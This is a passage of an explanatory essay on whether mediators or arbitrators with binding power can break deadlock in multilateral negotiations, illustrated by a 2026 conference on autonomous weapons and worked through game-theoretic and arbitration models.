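# Mediators with the power to decide: does binding discretion break deadlock in multilateral negotiations, including those on AI?

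## What it means to give a mediator the power to decide

A mediator is a third party who helps the sides in a dispute reach an agreement. Most mediators can only propose terms, which any side may reject. Sometimes the sides grant a third person binding discretion, which is authority, given in advance, to settle a matter by that person's own judgement in a way everyone must accept. Labour arbitrators have used it to fix wages, and in Bosnia an international official, the High Representative, has used it to impose laws. An empowered mediator is a mediator, envoy, chair or official who holds binding discretion over at least part of a dispute. This arrangement is appealing where nothing can pass without everyone's consent.

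The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons, works by consensus, so all 128 parties must agree before a conference can adopt a declaration (Antena 3, *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*). At the review conference of November 2026, more than 100 states asked for new law on autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human choosing each one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the last night. A majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the plan had become a "framework protocol", and after further concessions "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal on screen was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected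 to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The states soon adopted what remained.

A deadlock exists when no proposal has the consent of everyone whose consent is required. The conference was deadlocked on whether to start negotiating binding rules, the question most delegations had come to settle, and it adopted a text by taking that question out. Løvold reports no proposal to let one person choose the mandate, with all 128 states promising beforehand to accept the choice. If a delegate had proposed this, Russia would have had to agree to the procedure, then to the person, and then accept that person's decision.

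### Why negotiations deadlock

The simplest cause of deadlock is that no deal is acceptable to every party. Each party compares an offer with its disagreement outcome, which is what it gets without a deal. Negotiation teachers call a party's best option without a deal its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which might be going to court, taking a strike or forming another alliance. Sebenius's *BATNAs in Negotiation* traces the idea to the "disagreement point" of game theory. The contract zone is the set of agreements that every party prefers to its disagreement outcome. If two parties are dividing 100, and one can get 30 without a deal and the other 40, then any division that gives the first more than 30 and less than 60 lies in the zone. If they could get 65 and 45 without a deal, the zone would be empty, because those add up to more than 100. However many parties hold a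 veto, their disagreement outcomes must add up to less than the total for the zone to contain a deal.

If every possible division leaves some party worse off than having no deal, giving a mediator the power to decide cannot fix that. Uncertainty about the decision doesn't help either, because the parties' average shares across the possible decisions still add up to the same total. The parties might still agree to let the mediator decide if each is too optimistic about the outcome, but the disappointed party then has good reason to walk out.

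In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a contract zone usually exists even between states that go to war. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on its opponent, B. By fighting, A expects *p* − *a* and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* therefore leaves both better off than war would. The width of that range, *a* + *b*, equals their combined losses from fighting. Fearon found two mechanisms that could still stop the states from reaching a deal within it.

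One cause of deadlock is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and gains by exaggerating them. A government that would settle for 40 might insist on 55, and its opponent cannot tell the bluff from a real limit. Løvold writes that in Geneva, Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, which may have been true or a tactic.

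The other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain. Powell (2006) ties such problems to large, rapid shifts in power: a state that expects to be much stronger in five years cannot credibly promise to leave today's bargain alone. Territory like the Golan Heights raises the same difficulty, because whoever holds it bargains from a better position next time. Fearon had allowed that an issue nobody can split might leave no bargain that both sides prefer to war. Powell answered that such a bargain exists even then, since two states could draw lots, and each should prefer a chance at the prize without a war to the same chance with one. But the loser of the draw may fight anyway. Handing the decision to a third party is similar to drawing lots and has the same weakness.

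Finally, parties hold out for better terms. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two linked phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it in a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma (a game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if cheating becomes the rule). Fearon agreed with earlier theorists that a long future helps enforcement, because cheats have more to lose. But he showed that it also makes good initial terms more valuable, because the agreement will last longer, so states may bargain harder and delay.

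Of these causes, holding out seems the easiest to fix by giving a mediator the power to decide, because the mediator can end the wait by imposing a decision. Formal models of imposed decisions address the separate question of how the parties behave while they expect one.

### From carrying messages to deciding

Zartman and Touval's *International Mediation* (1985) draws on eight case studies, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966 and Algeria's part in freeing American hostages from Iran in 1981, and sorts what mediators do into three roles. A communicator carries messages and concessions between sides that dare not contact each other directly. A formulator redefines the issue or finds a formula that the parties are too committed to think of themselves. A manipulator uses resources and position to push the parties towards an agreement, perhaps a particular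 one. For example, Henry Kissinger, as American secretary of state, offered economic aid to white settlers in Rhodesia, and the Organization of American States and a development bank told quarrelling Latin American governments that they would get no development funds until they settled.

Even a mediator who acts as a manipulator cannot decide the outcome, and Zartman and Touval observe that a party under too much pressure may withdraw its acceptance of the mediation altogether. They distinguish arbitration from mediation by the parties' promise to accept the arbitrator's decision, called an award, before it is issued. Parties to a mediation make no such promise about the mediator's ideas. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on commercial settlements, similarly defines a mediator as a person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". In a United Nations lecture on that convention,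 Morris-Sharma also contrasts the arbitrator's imposed decision with a settlement that the parties reach themselves.

By that definition, "empowered mediator" is a contradiction in terms. The phrase is still useful because some people do both jobs: they carry messages, draft and cajole, and can settle the point themselves if talks fail. But having the authority to decide doesn't necessarily mean having more influence. A great power that can cut off aid may move a government further than an arbitrator who has only a signed promise to rely on.

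### How one decider differs from another

A mediator's power to decide can vary in scope and in how far rules limit the choice. It may cover a whole dispute or only a small part, such as one stretch of border or one clause of a text. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator may impose any settlement, while final-offer arbitration requires the arbitrator to choose one party's last offer unchanged, which leaves much less room for personal judgement.

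The mediator's decision must also be final. Some settlements take effect only after ratification, which is later approval by a parliament, a government or a referendum. If the losing side must still ratify the decision, then whatever the mediator's title, the decision is only a proposal.

The length of the appointment also matters. Parties who appoint someone for a single dispute know roughly what they are risking. A standing official will decide questions that nobody had in mind when making the appointment, and may be influenced by the hope of reappointment. Who appoints and removes the official therefore matters as much as the written powers. The parties may choose the decider jointly, or they may name an appointing authority, an outside person or body that chooses if they cannot agree. If any single party can dismiss the decider at will, that party still has a veto in practice.

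A decision can be legally binding on states even if no one enforces it. Courts can usually enforce a domestic award, but between states the obligation to comply normally rests on a treaty. Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires parties to carry out in good faith what they have agreed, so a government that rejects a decision it promised to accept breaks the law. Whether it faces consequences depends on what the winning side or other states are ready to do.

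### Full powers, and the case of Nicholas Trist

Diplomats call a person who can bind a state a plenipotentiary, meaning someone who holds "full powers". Under the Vienna Convention, full powers are a document in which a state names a person to negotiate, to adopt or authenticate a text, or to express the state's consent to a treaty. Article 7 requires an envoy to produce this document unless the states' practice or other circumstances show that they intended to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it. Ambassadors and conference delegates can adopt a text without it, but they need it to commit their state to the treaty.

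All this authority passes from one state to its own envoy. In 1966 the UN General Assembly called a "conference of plenipotentiaries" to write the law of treaties (United Nations, 2008). Those who met were national representatives, and such envoys can deadlock just as their governments can. An empowered mediator receives authority from all the parties to make decisions that bind them all.

Envoys sometimes go beyond their orders. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, gave examples in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). In 1908 the American minister to Romania signed two conventions, one with no authority and the other with full powers he had obtained by letting Washington think he would sign a different treaty. His government ratified both. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, an unauthorised act has no legal effect unless the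 state later confirms it. But if an authorised envoy ignores a restriction, Article 47 holds the state to its consent unless it had told the other negotiating states of that restriction beforehand.

States were once less free to refuse ratification than they are now. According to the commission, ratification was originally a check on the envoy's powers, and a sovereign who found them in order had to ratify. In the nineteenth century governments began to use ratification to put treaties under parliamentary control, and the treaty itself came to need approval.

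In 1847, President James K. Polk sent Nicholas Trist, the State Department's chief clerk, to Mexico to negotiate an end to the Mexican-American War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* (2026) recounts the negotiation. Polk ordered Trist home in October. Trist received the order in mid-November, answered with a 65-page letter of refusal, and kept negotiating until he signed a treaty on 2 February 1848. By then Polk wanted more land than the treaty gave, but it met the terms he had set in April 1847, and the war had grown unpopular. Polk told the cabinet that Congress would probably refuse men and money to continue the war if the treaty failed, and he sent it to the Senate.

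Trist had not legally bound anyone in Washington. Polk's covering letter, in the Miller Center's *Message Regarding Treaty Of Guadelupe Hidalgo*, accepted the main terms but asked the Senate to drop the tenth article, on land grants, which no instruction had authorised. A week later, in a *Special Message*, Polk wrote that the government might have disavowed everything Trist did after his recall. He argued that Mexico could not do the same, because its commissioners had signed with full knowledge of the recall. The Senate then consented with amendments, according to the official record of the *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*. Trist had changed Polk's disagreement outcome, because refusing the signed treaty meant turning down terms that Polk had once asked for, and perhaps losing the territory too. Trist lost his job and salary, and waited nearly two decades for Congress to pay him.

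### What would count as evidence

The simplest claim for giving mediators the power to decide is that it resolves deadlock. A dispute would support this claim if negotiations had really stalled, the parties then gave someone the power to decide, and they complied with a decision that still held years later. A settlement that the parties reached themselves because a decision was coming would also support it, while an award that the loser ignored would be evidence against it. But parties willing to hand over a decision may have been close to agreeing anyway, so a high success rate proves little without a comparison to similar disputes in which nobody had that power.

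A rival claim is that giving a mediator the power to decide shifts the dispute to the appointment. If the parties can guess how a candidate will decide, they may fight over whom to appoint as they fought over the substance, because the choice would settle the outcome. Zartman and Touval describe a mild form of this even among mediators who could only propose. When the Organization of African Unity set up a commission to mediate, the disputants had an implicit say in its membership, and the result was often a balanced slate of each side's friends. They also found that parties accept a partial mediator who can deliver the other side, as Pakistan accepted the Soviet Union despite its closeness to India. Parties may not accept a partial mediator whose decisions they cannot refuse. Long vacancies, and quarrels over candidates that divide the parties as the original dispute did, would support the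 claim, while quick appointments in bitter disputes would weaken it. The first two claims can also both be true, if the fight over the appointment is real but smaller than the fight it replaces.

The third claim is that the power is unnecessary or harmful, because a mediator without it does as well. Zartman and Touval give this some support, since in their cases leverage came above all from the parties' own need for a solution, which a mediator can intensify but not create. However, their evidence comes from studies of mediation, with no deciders for comparison. The power would be unnecessary if mediators without it settled comparable disputes as often, on terms that lasted as long. It would be harmful if it had a chilling effect, meaning that parties became less willing to compromise because they expected a third party to decide. They would then reach fewer voluntary settlements, make offers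 that stayed further apart, and return to the decider with every new quarrel.

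## How the prospect of an imposed decision changes bargaining

Suppose a union and a city are dividing 100, and a strike would leave each of them with 35. Both prefer any deal that gives the union between 35 and 65 to a strike, so the contract zone is 30 wide. Then the legislature bans strikes and sends every unsettled dispute to an arbitrator. If talks fail, the union now gets the arbitrator's award minus the cost of obtaining it, and the city gets the rest of the 100 minus its own costs. Neither side knows the award while it bargains, so each has to forecast it.

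The union expects the arbitrator to award it 65, while the city expects the award to be 45. If arbitration costs each side 5 in fees, preparation and delay, the union will accept no less than 60. The city expects to keep the other 55 but lose 5 to these costs, leaving it 50, so it will concede at most 50. No settlement satisfies both, so the arbitrator decides. The two sides had room to settle under the threat of a strike but have none under the threat of arbitration, though they are dividing the same sum.

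If arbitration costs each side 12, A's minimum drops to 53 and B's maximum rises to 57, so both would accept any share for A from 53 to 57. Their forecasts are still 20 apart, but settling saves them 24 between them. Two optimistic sides settle only when avoiding arbitration saves them more in total than the gap between their forecasts, so cheaper and faster arbitration can send more disputes to the arbitrator. Pessimism makes settlement easier. If A expected 45 and B expected A to get 65, both would accept any share for A from 45 to 65, even if arbitration were free.

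If the parties don't agree, the arbitrator decides, so the dispute ends either way. That is an advantage over a long strike or a stalled conference. But here a legislature imposed the arbitration on A and B. Governments usually have to consent to arbitration, and one that does well without a deal will compare having no deal with the award it expects before it signs.

### Why an unpredictable arbitrator can help the parties settle

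In a 1966 article, Carl Stevens asked whether compulsory arbitration was compatible with bargaining. He wanted a procedure that would leave the parties uncertain enough about the award to "seek security in agreement". In *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain* (1979), Farber and Katz worked out when uncertainty leads parties to agree.

Their answer depends on risk aversion. A risk-averse party prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 40 or 60, and will accept a little less than the average award to avoid the gamble. Suppose A and B forecast the same average award, with the same standard deviation *s* (roughly, the typical distance between the actual award and the average). Let *r* and *t* measure the risk aversion of A and B. In Farber and Katz's model A gives up ½*rs*² for certainty and B gives up ½*ts*², so the contract zone has this width:

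width = ½*s*²(*r* + *t*)

Any gap between optimistic forecasts is subtracted from the width, and the costs of arbitration add to it.

Suppose both sides expect an award of 55 for A, with a standard deviation of 10, and *r* and *t* are both 0.04. Each side will then give up 2 points to avoid the risk, so the zone runs from 53 to 57 even if arbitration is free. If the standard deviation falls to 5, the zone shrinks to a quarter of its width, from 54.5 to 55.5. This much caution is far too little to close the 20-point gap between A's and B's original forecasts.

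The formula also covers a party that likes to gamble, for which *r* or *t* is negative. If one side's taste for risk outweighs the other side's caution, the zone disappears and more uncertainty makes things worse. Farber and Katz thought that caution probably prevails, since wages are union members' main income and only one of a city's many expenses, but they had little evidence. But a public employer may welcome the gamble if it can blame a bad award on the arbitrator and take the credit for a good one, as Farber and Katz (1977) pointed out in an earlier draft with the same title. Governments negotiating a treaty can do the same. A minister who cannot be seen to concede might prefer to lose an arbitration, and would then be more willing to appoint an arbitrator but less willing to settle once one was in place.

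Major League Baseball, which sends unresolved salary disputes to arbitration, fits the view that the prospect of an imposed decision encourages agreement. More than 80 per cent of the negotiations that could go to an arbitrator end in agreement, and *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (2007) attributes this to risk aversion on at least one side.

Parties tend to become less uncertain about an arbitration procedure as it is used. When it is new, their forecasts of the award may differ widely. As awards accumulate, these forecasts converge, which widens the contract zone, but the range of awards each party expects also narrows, which shrinks it. Farber and Katz therefore warned against judging a procedure by its first years. A single arbitration between two governments provides no series of awards to learn from, so the governments remain uncertain and may remain optimistic.

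Farber and Katz called it "counterproductive" to let an arbitrator also mediate, because the arbitrator would give away hints about the likely award, and any deal the parties then reached would probably be close to that award. They object to deals that merely copy the award, but such a deal is still a success if the aim is to end a deadlock on any tolerable terms.

### Who gains from a negotiated settlement

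Even when the arbitrator never issues an award, the expected award shapes the deal. Suppose A is twice as risk-averse as B, with *r* at 0.04 and *t* at 0.02, and both again expect 55 with a standard deviation of 10. A will accept as little as 53, and B will concede as much as 56. If they split the difference, A gets 54.5, slightly less than the average award, because A is more averse to the risk of arbitration. To get 55, A would have to win two thirds of the zone between 53 and 56.

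If a new arbitrator's awards average 60, the zone moves up by 5 and so does the settlement, to 59.5. The difference between A's negotiated and arbitrated outcomes remains half a point. Farber and Katz used this result to criticise studies that tested for arbitrator bias by comparing negotiated wages with arbitrated ones. A biased arbitrator shifts both by the same amount, so the comparison cannot reveal the bias.

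The extreme case is an arbitrator whose award everyone can predict. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, recount an early argument by the economist Vincent Crawford. If both sides know that the award will be 55, neither has a reason to accept worse terms. If arbitration costs anything, they will settle on 55 themselves rather than have the arbitrator impose it. Ashenfelter and Bloom point out that this isn't bargaining, since the parties are only saving the arbitrator's fee. An outsider who saw that almost nobody used the procedure would wrongly conclude that it encourages bargaining.

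*Compulsory Arbitration, Arbitral Risk and Negotiated Settlements* (Crawford, 1982) extended the argument to disputes over several issues. Without uncertainty about the award, conventional and final-offer arbitration lead to the same settlements under very general conditions. The settlement then depends on the arbitrator's views, so parties who can predict a candidate's awards have a strong reason to argue over who is appointed.

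### How a decider can discourage concessions

Arbitration can chill bargaining simply by leaving no contract zone, as with the optimists A and B. The more familiar explanation is an old complaint, summarised by Gabuthy (2014), that parties who expect an arbitrator to compromise between their positions have a reason to exaggerate their claims and avoid concessions.

Suppose an arbitrator gives half the weight to a private view of what is fair and half to the midpoint between the two sides' positions. If A lowers its demand from 80 to 70, the midpoint falls by 5 and the award falls by 2.5. B may never concede anything in return. If A raises its demand to 90, the award rises by 2.5, and each further increase of 10 adds another 2.5, however high the demand already is.

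Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, proved that under this rule the two sides' offers move apart without limit, however risk-averse the sides are. Risk aversion has no effect because an exaggerated demand shifts every possible award in the same direction without changing their spread. Armstrong also examined an arbitrator who gives the offers less weight the further apart they are, and found that the offers of risk-neutral parties still move apart without limit.

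Nobody in a real wage dispute demands an infinite raise, and Armstrong concedes that conventional arbitrators may in practice consider how reasonable an offer is. But the models do show that parties have a reason to exaggerate when the arbitrator's award depends on their positions. They have no such reason if the arbitrator ignores the offers or never learns what the parties offered each other in the talks. This is a problem for a mediator with the power to decide, who has heard every concession before making the decision. A party that hints it could accept 60 may find that 60 has become the starting point for the award.

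### Final-offer arbitration

Stevens's remedy was final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer and cannot compromise between them. An extreme offer is then likely to lose, and early supporters hoped that fear of losing would bring the two offers closer together.

In the usual model, the arbitrator has a private view of the fair award and picks the offer closer to it. Party A, which wants a high figure, wins if the arbitrator's view is above the midpoint of the two offers. Ashenfelter and Bloom noticed that a temptation to compromise doesn't change which offer wins, because averaging a view above the midpoint with the midpoint still gives a figure above the midpoint.

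Whether the offers meet depends on what A gains by asking for more. Suppose both sides offer 55, which is also the median of the arbitrator's possible views, and those views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If A raises its demand to 59, the midpoint between the offers becomes 57, and the arbitrator chooses A's offer about 42 per cent of the time. Otherwise A gets B's offer of 55, so its average result rises to about 56.7. B can gain in the same way by offering less, so the two offers move apart.

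They stop separating when one more point of demand costs as much as it brings in. For parties indifferent to risk, each offer ends up at this distance from the median:

distance = 1 / (2*f*)

Here *f* is the probability density at the median, roughly the chance that the arbitrator's view falls within a one-point band around it. On the bell curve in the example, *f* is about 0.04, so each offer lies about 12.5 points from the median, with A asking for 67.5 and B offering 42.5. If A demands one more point, it gains that point in the half of cases it wins, an average gain of 0.5. But the higher demand also moves the midpoint between the offers up by half a point, which lowers A's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. Winning gives A 25 points more than losing, so the average loss is also about 0.5 and offsets the gain.

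*Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) found that for most common distributions the offers stay two or more standard deviations apart. Final-offer arbitration therefore limits exaggeration but does not remove it. It also produces awards that neither side would have chosen as a compromise. In the example, the award is either 42.5 or 67.5, although both sides would have been content with 55.

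Risk aversion brings the two sides' offers closer together. In Armstrong's wage example, the arbitrator's view has an average of $0 and a standard deviation of $100. Parties indifferent to risk would make offers about $251 apart. Two equally cautious parties make offers $126 apart, and their contract zone runs only from −$19 to $19. When the union is more cautious than the employer, it makes a more moderate offer than it would against an equally cautious employer, and the employer takes advantage with a tougher one.

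Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the more cautious party makes a more moderate offer, which is more likely to win. Negotiated deals nevertheless favour the less cautious party, which can exploit the other side's wish to avoid the hearing. Farber also found that more uncertainty about the arbitrator's view widens the contract zone, so more disputes may settle, but pushes the final offers apart, so those that do not settle end in more extreme awards.

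Other rules can bring the offers together. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1986) proposed that the arbitrator choose between the offers only when the arbitrator's own view falls between them, or when the offers meet or cross, and otherwise impose that view. Under this rule, A gains nothing from a high demand when the arbitrator strongly favours A, because A would get the arbitrator's generous figure anyway, but the demand still hurts A in close cases by moving the midpoint between the offers against it. If the arbitrator's likely views follow a symmetrical bell curve, both offers converge on the median. Armstrong reported in 2004 that such alternatives did not seem to have been adopted.

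These results depend on how the arbitrator chooses. *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"* argued that final-offer arbitration is very effective under a different model of the arbitrator. But Gabuthy's model casts doubt on the general belief that it produces more settlements than conventional arbitration. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* found at least as many disputes in the laboratory under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration.

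A more basic difficulty for treaty negotiations is that Armstrong's model, like most of the others, reduces the dispute to a single number. Negotiators could submit final offers on a budget contribution or an emissions quota, but two rival drafts of a clause on autonomous weapons have no obvious midpoint, and a delegation could hide a radical change inside a draft that looks moderate.

### A mediator who does as well as an arbitrator

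*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) makes the strongest theoretical case that binding discretion is unnecessary. It proves that, in its model, a mediator who can only recommend a settlement prevents war as often as an arbitrator who can enforce one.

Suppose two players dispute a prize worth 100, and war would leave only 80 of it. Each player has a 40 per cent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and each knows only its own strength. Equally matched players get 40 each from a war, while a strong player fighting a weak one gets 60 and leaves the weak player with 20.

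An even split of 100 gives players more than war does on average, but strong players refuse it because they expect 52 from war. They expect 60 against a weak opponent and 40 against a strong one, and weak opponents are more likely. To satisfy strong players, a third party has to offer them more than 50 when they face weak ones, which gives weak players a reason to claim to be strong.

The arbitrator deals with this by making it risky to claim strength. Both players report their strength in private. If at least one reports weakness, the arbitrator always imposes a settlement. If both claim to be strong, the arbitrator sometimes lets them fight. That risk is much worse for a weak player than for a strong one, because a weak player who bluffs may end up fighting a truly strong opponent and get 20.

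With these numbers, the arbitrator's best plan under Hörner and colleagues' formulas is to split the prize evenly between equal players when there is a settlement, and to give a strong player 57.5 against a weak one. When both players claim to be strong, the arbitrator quits in 62.5 per cent of cases. Both are strong 16 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of war is 10 per cent.

A mediator cannot use this plan as it stands, because a strong player would infer from a recommendation of 57.5 that its opponent is weak, then reject the recommendation and fight for 60. When a strong player faces a weak one, the mediator instead recommends 60 for the strong player in three cases out of four and an even split in the fourth, so the strong player still averages 57.5.

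The strong player accepts the even split because it cannot tell why the mediator has recommended it. The mediator also recommends an even split to some pairs of strong players. With these numbers, a strong player who is recommended 50 is equally likely to be facing a weak opponent or a strong one. War would bring it 60 against a weak opponent and 40 against a strong one, an average of 50, so it has nothing to gain by fighting. The chance of war is again 10 per cent. By partly hiding one side's weakness, the mediator achieves the same result as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement.

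The mediator's advantage comes from confidentiality. If the players announce their strength to each other directly, nobody can hide a weak player's weakness, and the lowest chance of war they can achieve with the same numbers is 13 per cent. Hörner and colleagues connect this to shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator meets each side separately, as Kissinger did in the Middle East in the 1970s.

### Where that result stops

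The mediator in the model must be able to quit. When both players claim to be strong, both are telling the truth, and each would get 50 from an even split but only 40 from war. The mediator must still quit in most of these cases, because weak players would bluff if the mediator always stayed. Few mediators would find it easy to quit with a deal in reach. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

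An arbitrator with the same difficulty does worse. In this model, strong players refuse to take part if the arbitrator must rule in every case. Because a settlement is certain, weak players can copy whatever strong players say at no risk, so strong players average no more than 50, less than the 52 they expect from war. An empowered mediator appointed to end a deadlock would normally have to rule in every case.

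Binding discretion is worth more when states agree to it in a treaty, before they know which disputes will arise, than when they are already in a dispute. The players in the model know their strength when they decide whether to accept arbitration. If they had to decide before either knew, each would expect 40 from war, and both would sign a binding promise to split the prize evenly in every case. War would then never happen, whereas a mediator can only reduce the chance of war to 10 per cent.

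Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the players keep secret. In *Mediation and Peace*, each player's secret is its strength, which affects what its opponent would get from a war. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay studied players whose secret was their own cost of fighting, and found no advantage for shuttle diplomacy over direct talks. The model in *Mediation and Peace* also has only two players and an unbiased mediator with no money or independent information. Its proof does not cover a conference of 128 states where each can block the text and some delegations would compare what the mediator had told them in confidence.

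Even so, the result weakens a common argument for letting mediators impose decisions. If a negotiation has stalled because each side is hiding its strength, the mediator may need private access to both sides more than that power.

### Why parties fight harder over lasting deals

Deadlock can also occur when nobody is hiding anything, which leaves a mediator no private information to manage. Fearon describes such a case in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, where he argues that a long future makes states bargain harder. Two states know each other's costs and both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which deal is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give way.

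Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total. One deal gives the first state 0.6 and the second 0.4, and the other deal reverses the shares. While they hold out, each state also loses 0.1 a year. The states discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, so a low *r* means that they care a great deal about later years. Unless one of them gives way at once, Fearon's formula for the average delay is:

delay = *g* / (*r*(1 + *c* − *g*))

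Here *g*, the difference between a state's shares under the two deals, is 0.2, and *c*, the two states' combined yearly loss, is also 0.2. The average delay is four years if *r* is 5 per cent and eight years if *r* is 2.5 per cent. A state that cares more about the future gains more from the better deal and loses less by waiting for it. Fearon notes that the same reasoning applies to how long a deal will last, so states should argue longer over a permanent regime than over a one-off intervention to steady a currency.

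The model allows only two deals. Fearon justifies this by observing that leaders often must rebuild a coalition at home before they can make a new offer. Governments that could propose any division might settle sooner. In some versions of the game, one state gives way immediately, which means long delays are possible but not certain.

If an arbitrator will rule on a fixed date, neither state can win by holding out past that date. But if the ruling will last for decades, a favourable ruling is as valuable as a favourable deal, so states have as much reason to hold out over the arbitrator's mandate as they had over the terms. States might be more willing to let a third party set an interim rule that expires after three years than to let one draw a permanent border.

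Enforcement also affects whether parties are willing to accept binding discretion. Fearon points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect no agreement to hold, and may concede the better deal without intending to observe it. They could agree to an arbitrator just as easily, so quick consent to binding discretion may only mean that the parties do not expect anyone to make them comply.

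## Why choosing the decision-maker can repeat the original dispute

An arbitrator can stop parties from holding out, but somebody has to appoint the arbitrator. In a wage dispute the law often settles how. Governments negotiating a treaty usually have to agree on the person themselves, and a simple argument suggests that they will fail for the same reason that they failed to agree on terms. It has three premises:

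1. Each party can foresee what each candidate would decide.
2. Each party can veto any candidate.
3. A party vetoes a candidate whose decision it expects to like less than deadlock.

The parties can therefore appoint only someone whose decision they would all have accepted as a deal. If no such deal exists, some party will veto each candidate. If several exist and each party was holding out for the one it preferred, each can now hold out for the candidate who would choose that deal.

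The argument goes back to the political scientist William Riker's article *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980). Theorists had found that majority voting seldom has a stable result, because whatever policy is in force, some majority usually prefers another. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) cite the slogan "anything can happen". Some hoped that institutions would supply the missing stability, but Riker answered that people judge an institution by the policies they expect from it, so those who lose under it will try to replace it. He called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", which last longer than policies but not for ever.

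Riker was writing about majorities, which can overturn almost anything. Where every party has a veto, the same reasoning implies the opposite problem, that the parties will carry their disagreement into the choice of decision-maker and remain deadlocked.

### Three candidates and three vetoes

Suppose governments A, B and C must agree on one of three candidates. The table shows what each candidate's decision is worth to each government, counting deadlock as 0. The last four rows show the average value of drawing the candidate at random.

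| Appointment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| Candidate 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Candidate 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Draw among all three | 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Draw between 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Draw between 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Draw between 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

Government A vetoes candidate 2, B vetoes candidate 1 and C vetoes candidate 3. Each candidate would win a two-to-one majority over deadlock, but the post stays empty because the choice must be unanimous. All three governments prefer a random draw among the candidates to deadlock, so they should all agree to one.

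The government that loses the draw then wants to leave. If the draw selects candidate 1, B gets −1 by staying and 0 by leaving. Each candidate would make one government want to leave, so without a penalty for leaving, every draw ends in deadlock, and governments that foresee this have no reason to hold one. A penalty of more than 1 would keep the loser in.

The governments may also argue about which names go into the draw. A does best if the draw is between candidates 1 and 3, B if it is between 2 and 3, and C if it is between 1 and 2. This dispute is milder than the one over candidates because every government prefers any of these draws to deadlock, though each may still hold out for the draw it likes best.

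The example assumes that the governments cannot pay each other. If A could pay B 2 to accept candidate 1, the governments would get 3, 1 and 3, and they would not need a draw.

If the governments know what each candidate would decide, they seem to have no need for a person. They could write the three decisions down as treaty texts and draw one at random, which would give each government the same value on average without paying for a hearing. A person is worth appointing only to do something a text can't, such as responding to facts that nobody has yet. Suppose two states share a river, and the upstream state can safely take 60 units of water in a wet year but only 30 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, a fixed quota of either amount will be wrong half the time, while an official who checks the river can set the right quota every year.

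Even here, if only the water level matters, the states can write the gauge reading into the treaty and do without the official. They need a person for circumstances they can't list beforehand. A candidate's decisions are hardest to predict in those circumstances, so the argument that states will deadlock over the appointment is weakest there.

### Candidates whose views are unknown

Suppose the governments know that each of the three candidates holds a different position from the table, but not which candidate holds which. Each government then values every candidate as much as the draw among all three, so none has a reason to veto anyone.

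Parties read a candidate's past awards and speeches to predict how the candidate would rule, and may then dispute what the record shows. Candidates who want more work also have a reason to manage their records. Klement and Neeman (2012) modelled this in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, with arbitrators who may work on up to two cases, earn a fee for each, and also value deciding correctly. Suppose the fee is worth 3 and a correct decision 1, and a correct ruling for an employer would lead unions to reject the arbitrator next time. Ruling correctly is then worth 4 in total, compared with 7 for ruling wrongly for the union now and correctly in the next case.

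Klement and Neeman concluded that publishing arbitrators' win/loss records helps parties avoid biased arbitrators but can lead unbiased ones to make wrong decisions. A balanced record may even be a sign of such decisions. Where only one side returns often, arbitrators have a reason to favour that side. Klement and Neeman cite research on securities disputes that found arbitrators had more reason to please brokers when the parties controlled the selection.

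In the non-binding court arbitration programmes that Klement and Neeman compare, California let litigants veto a proposed arbitrator without giving a reason, while New York assigned one at random and allowed no such veto. Without that veto, an arbitrator has less reason to look balanced, but the parties lose their protection against a biased one.

### Many issues and long terms

A party may accept a decision-maker who will sometimes rule against it if there will be many rulings. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), similarly argues that one can judge a voting rule only by its results over a series of issues. If each ruling is equally likely to leave a party 4 points better off or 2 points worse off than deadlock, the party has a 50 per cent chance of being worse off after one ruling, but only about a 9 per cent chance of being worse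 off overall after nine independent rulings.

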